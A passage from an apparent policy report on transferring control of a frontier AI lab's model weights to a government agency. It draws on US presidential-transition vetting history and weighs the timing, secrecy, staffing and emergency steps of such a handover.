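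Vetting accounted for much of the delay in appointments. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Hogue, 2004) reports that selecting and vetting people for top security posts typically took more than two-thirds of the time between inauguration and confirmation. In 2001 this stage lasted, on average, until about two months after the inauguration, while the Senate confirmed most of the nominees within 30 days.

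The Commission recommended that candidates give the FBI the names of transition staff before the election, and that the outgoing government give the president-elect a classified inventory of threats, secret operations and pending decisions on the use of force. Congress changed the law in December 2004 to let candidates request clearances before the election. The US Code (2020) requires investigators to finish by the day after the election, "to the fullest extent practicable". The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that the law speeds up vetting without loosening the standards, and that candidates don't have to use it.

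The Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Transition Guide* describes how the teams used the law from 2008 to 2020:

| Team | Use of early clearances |
|---|---|
| Obama, 2008 | Submitted an estimated 150 to 200 names |
| McCain, 2008 | Submitted none |
| Clinton, 2016 | Submitted about 150 names; four people had clearances by election day |
| Trump, 2016 | Submitted about 50 names, then relied mainly on people who already had clearances |
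| Biden, 2020 | 200 to 250 people received clearances between the election and the inauguration |

Going by these numbers, the law can produce cleared people in time, though Clinton's four suggest that it often misses its deadline. The numbers don't show that governments became ready sooner. *Presidential Transitions are a Perilous Moment for National Security* (Partnership for Public Service, 2023) reports that by day 30, none of the last four presidents had filled or made nominations for more than 55% of some 30 top security posts. Three of the four took office after the law passed. This is an imperfect test of the law, because nominees can't be cleared until someone chooses them. Congress also urged the Senate to vote on early security nominations within 30 days, but didn't require it to (Partnership for Public Service, 2020). Clearing the agency's 40 people early will similarly achieve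 little if nobody has the power to appoint them.

In 2024 Donald Trump's transition team delayed its agreements with the government and lost roughly six weeks of work with the agencies. *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* (Monti, Blachman and Haddad, 2025) reports that the FBI could not process background checks until the team signed an agreement on 4 December, and that far fewer team members than usual got clearances. Many had worked in the same agencies during Trump's first term, which made up for some of the lost time.

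Officials had instructions to share information only with people on an official list. Some agencies reported that people not on the list arrived anyway, or asked employees for physical or electronic access. The team used private email addresses at several domains, and some requests to agencies were fake. Larkmoor and the agency should exchange a list of names and agree on a secure way to check them before anyone asks for access.

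Trump's team also considered granting access first and checking later. Political Wire's *Trump Will Grant Sweeping Security Clearances* (2024) cites a November 2024 Guardian report of a plan for the president-elect to give his cabinet picks clearances, with FBI checks only after the new government had taken over the bureau. The FBI would then have been investigating colleagues of its own new leaders. For the same reason, an AI agency shouldn't vet its own leaders.

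The old holder should not see the results either. In 2008 the outgoing White House said it did not know which of the candidates' staff had clearances, or how many did (White House 2008).

### A short window or careful work

Larkmoor's handover takes 41 weeks, but a minister might ask for it to be done in nine. Suppose the rate of loss is 1.5 times normal for the 32 weeks before the keys change and three times normal for the last nine. The handover then carries as much risk as 75 ordinary weeks (48 + 27). A nine-week handover followed by 32 weeks of normal work would carry less risk only if the rate of loss during the handover stayed below about 4.8 times normal.

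The careful plan looks better once it includes the hardening. If that work halves the rate from week 12, the total falls to 46.5 weeks. A rushed team could harden the lab in the 12 weeks after its handover, but to match the careful plan it would have to keep the rate from rising 2.7-fold during the rush, which is less than the tripling assumed for the last nine weeks of the careful plan. The rushed team also wouldn't have the 19 weeks needed to clear Larkmoor's 300 staff.

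A fast transfer is safer when waiting is dangerous. If the news leaks on the first day, staff start leaving, and the rate triples for the whole transfer, the slow plan without hardening carries as much risk as 123 ordinary weeks. Rushing would then be better unless it raised the rate more than tenfold. All these multiples are illustrative, but an agency can watch for events that would change them, such as resignations or signs of an intruder.

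### Announcement or surprise

Secrecy protects the transfer from attackers who follow the news during the first 12 weeks, and it gives unhappy staff less time to copy files. It can't last through the security clearances, because 300 people can't fill in government forms and name referees without somebody talking. It is better to announce the handover when the hardening is finished and the offers are ready than to wait until the press reports it.

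An earlier announcement is better if rumours have already started, or if the agency can't prepare without the staff's help. Surprise is better if the current holder might copy the weights or sabotage the system to stop the handover. But a surprise handover needs more security-cleared outsiders from the start, since the agency can't count on the existing staff.

Control may also change hands without an announcement. *Soft Nationalization* considers a takeover modeled on the Manhattan Project unrealistic and expects the US government to take control of frontier AI gradually. A gradual transfer avoids a single dangerous week, but it may also mean that nobody ever takes an inventory or decides who has the final say. A company and a government could address this by treating the transfer of each new power, such as the right to halt training, as a small cutover with its own date and named commander.

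### An overlap or a clean break

An overlap between existing staff and new leaders preserves knowledge. Clarke's staff knew how counterterrorism worked when their new superiors didn't. In January 2025, incoming leaders reassigned many senior career officials within days. Monti and colleagues report that some ended up in jobs they had not prepared for.

But an overlap also leaves more people with access, and some may want the handover to fail, as Lilienthal suspected Groves did in 1947. A clean break is better if there is good reason to distrust the old team and someone else can run the system. Otherwise, Larkmoor's engineers can stay with reduced powers. From the cutover, they could answer questions and repair faults, but open the weights only with an agency colleague present.

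### When a government acts within days

A government may not have 41 weeks if spies are copying the weights, a war has begun or the company is collapsing. It can still carry out a short version of most steps.

| Step | In the first three days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List running copies and known backups | Two full searches |
| Security | Block copying and large outgoing transfers; save the logs | Hardening and attack tests |
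| Vetting | Send people who already have clearances | Investigate the lab's staff |
| Staff terms | Guarantee six months' pay in writing | Long-term contracts |
| Command | Name one commander and a deputy, and tell every administrator | A fuller order of succession |
| Keys | Close open sessions and replace administrator credentials | Split the new key and re-encrypt backups |
| Authority | Issue a written order that cites a law | Review by a court |
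| Overlap | Require one person from each institution for any access to the weights | Ordinary shifts |
| Revocation and destruction | Suspend only people under suspicion | Everything else |

The block on copying should come first, because no later step can undo a theft. The government must also name a commander, replace administrator credentials and keep the people who run the machines. Full vetting can wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, US rules allow temporary eligibility, and an agency head can grant emergency access to deal with an imminent threat. Destroying copies should also wait, because a copy may be evidence or the only working backup.

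If the government doesn't need the model during the emergency, the safest course is usually to switch it off. Staff can encrypt the weights, split the key among the company, the agency and a judge or inspector, and then go through the nine steps at a normal pace. Customers would lose the service, which could do serious harm if hospitals or power companies depended on it. In that case, the government could keep those uses running and stop the rest.

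Officials may also want to move the weights out of a building that is under attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that an enemy might destroy a secure site to force the work into a less secure one. Unless the building is about to fall, guarding it and shutting the system down is probably safer than moving the weights by convoy.

An emergency is also the easiest excuse for a seizure. The order should expire after a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, unless a court or legislature renews it, and it should forbid the government to make new copies of the system. If a judge later finds the takeover unlawful, as the Supreme Court did with the steel mills, the company can get its system back without the government keeping a copy.
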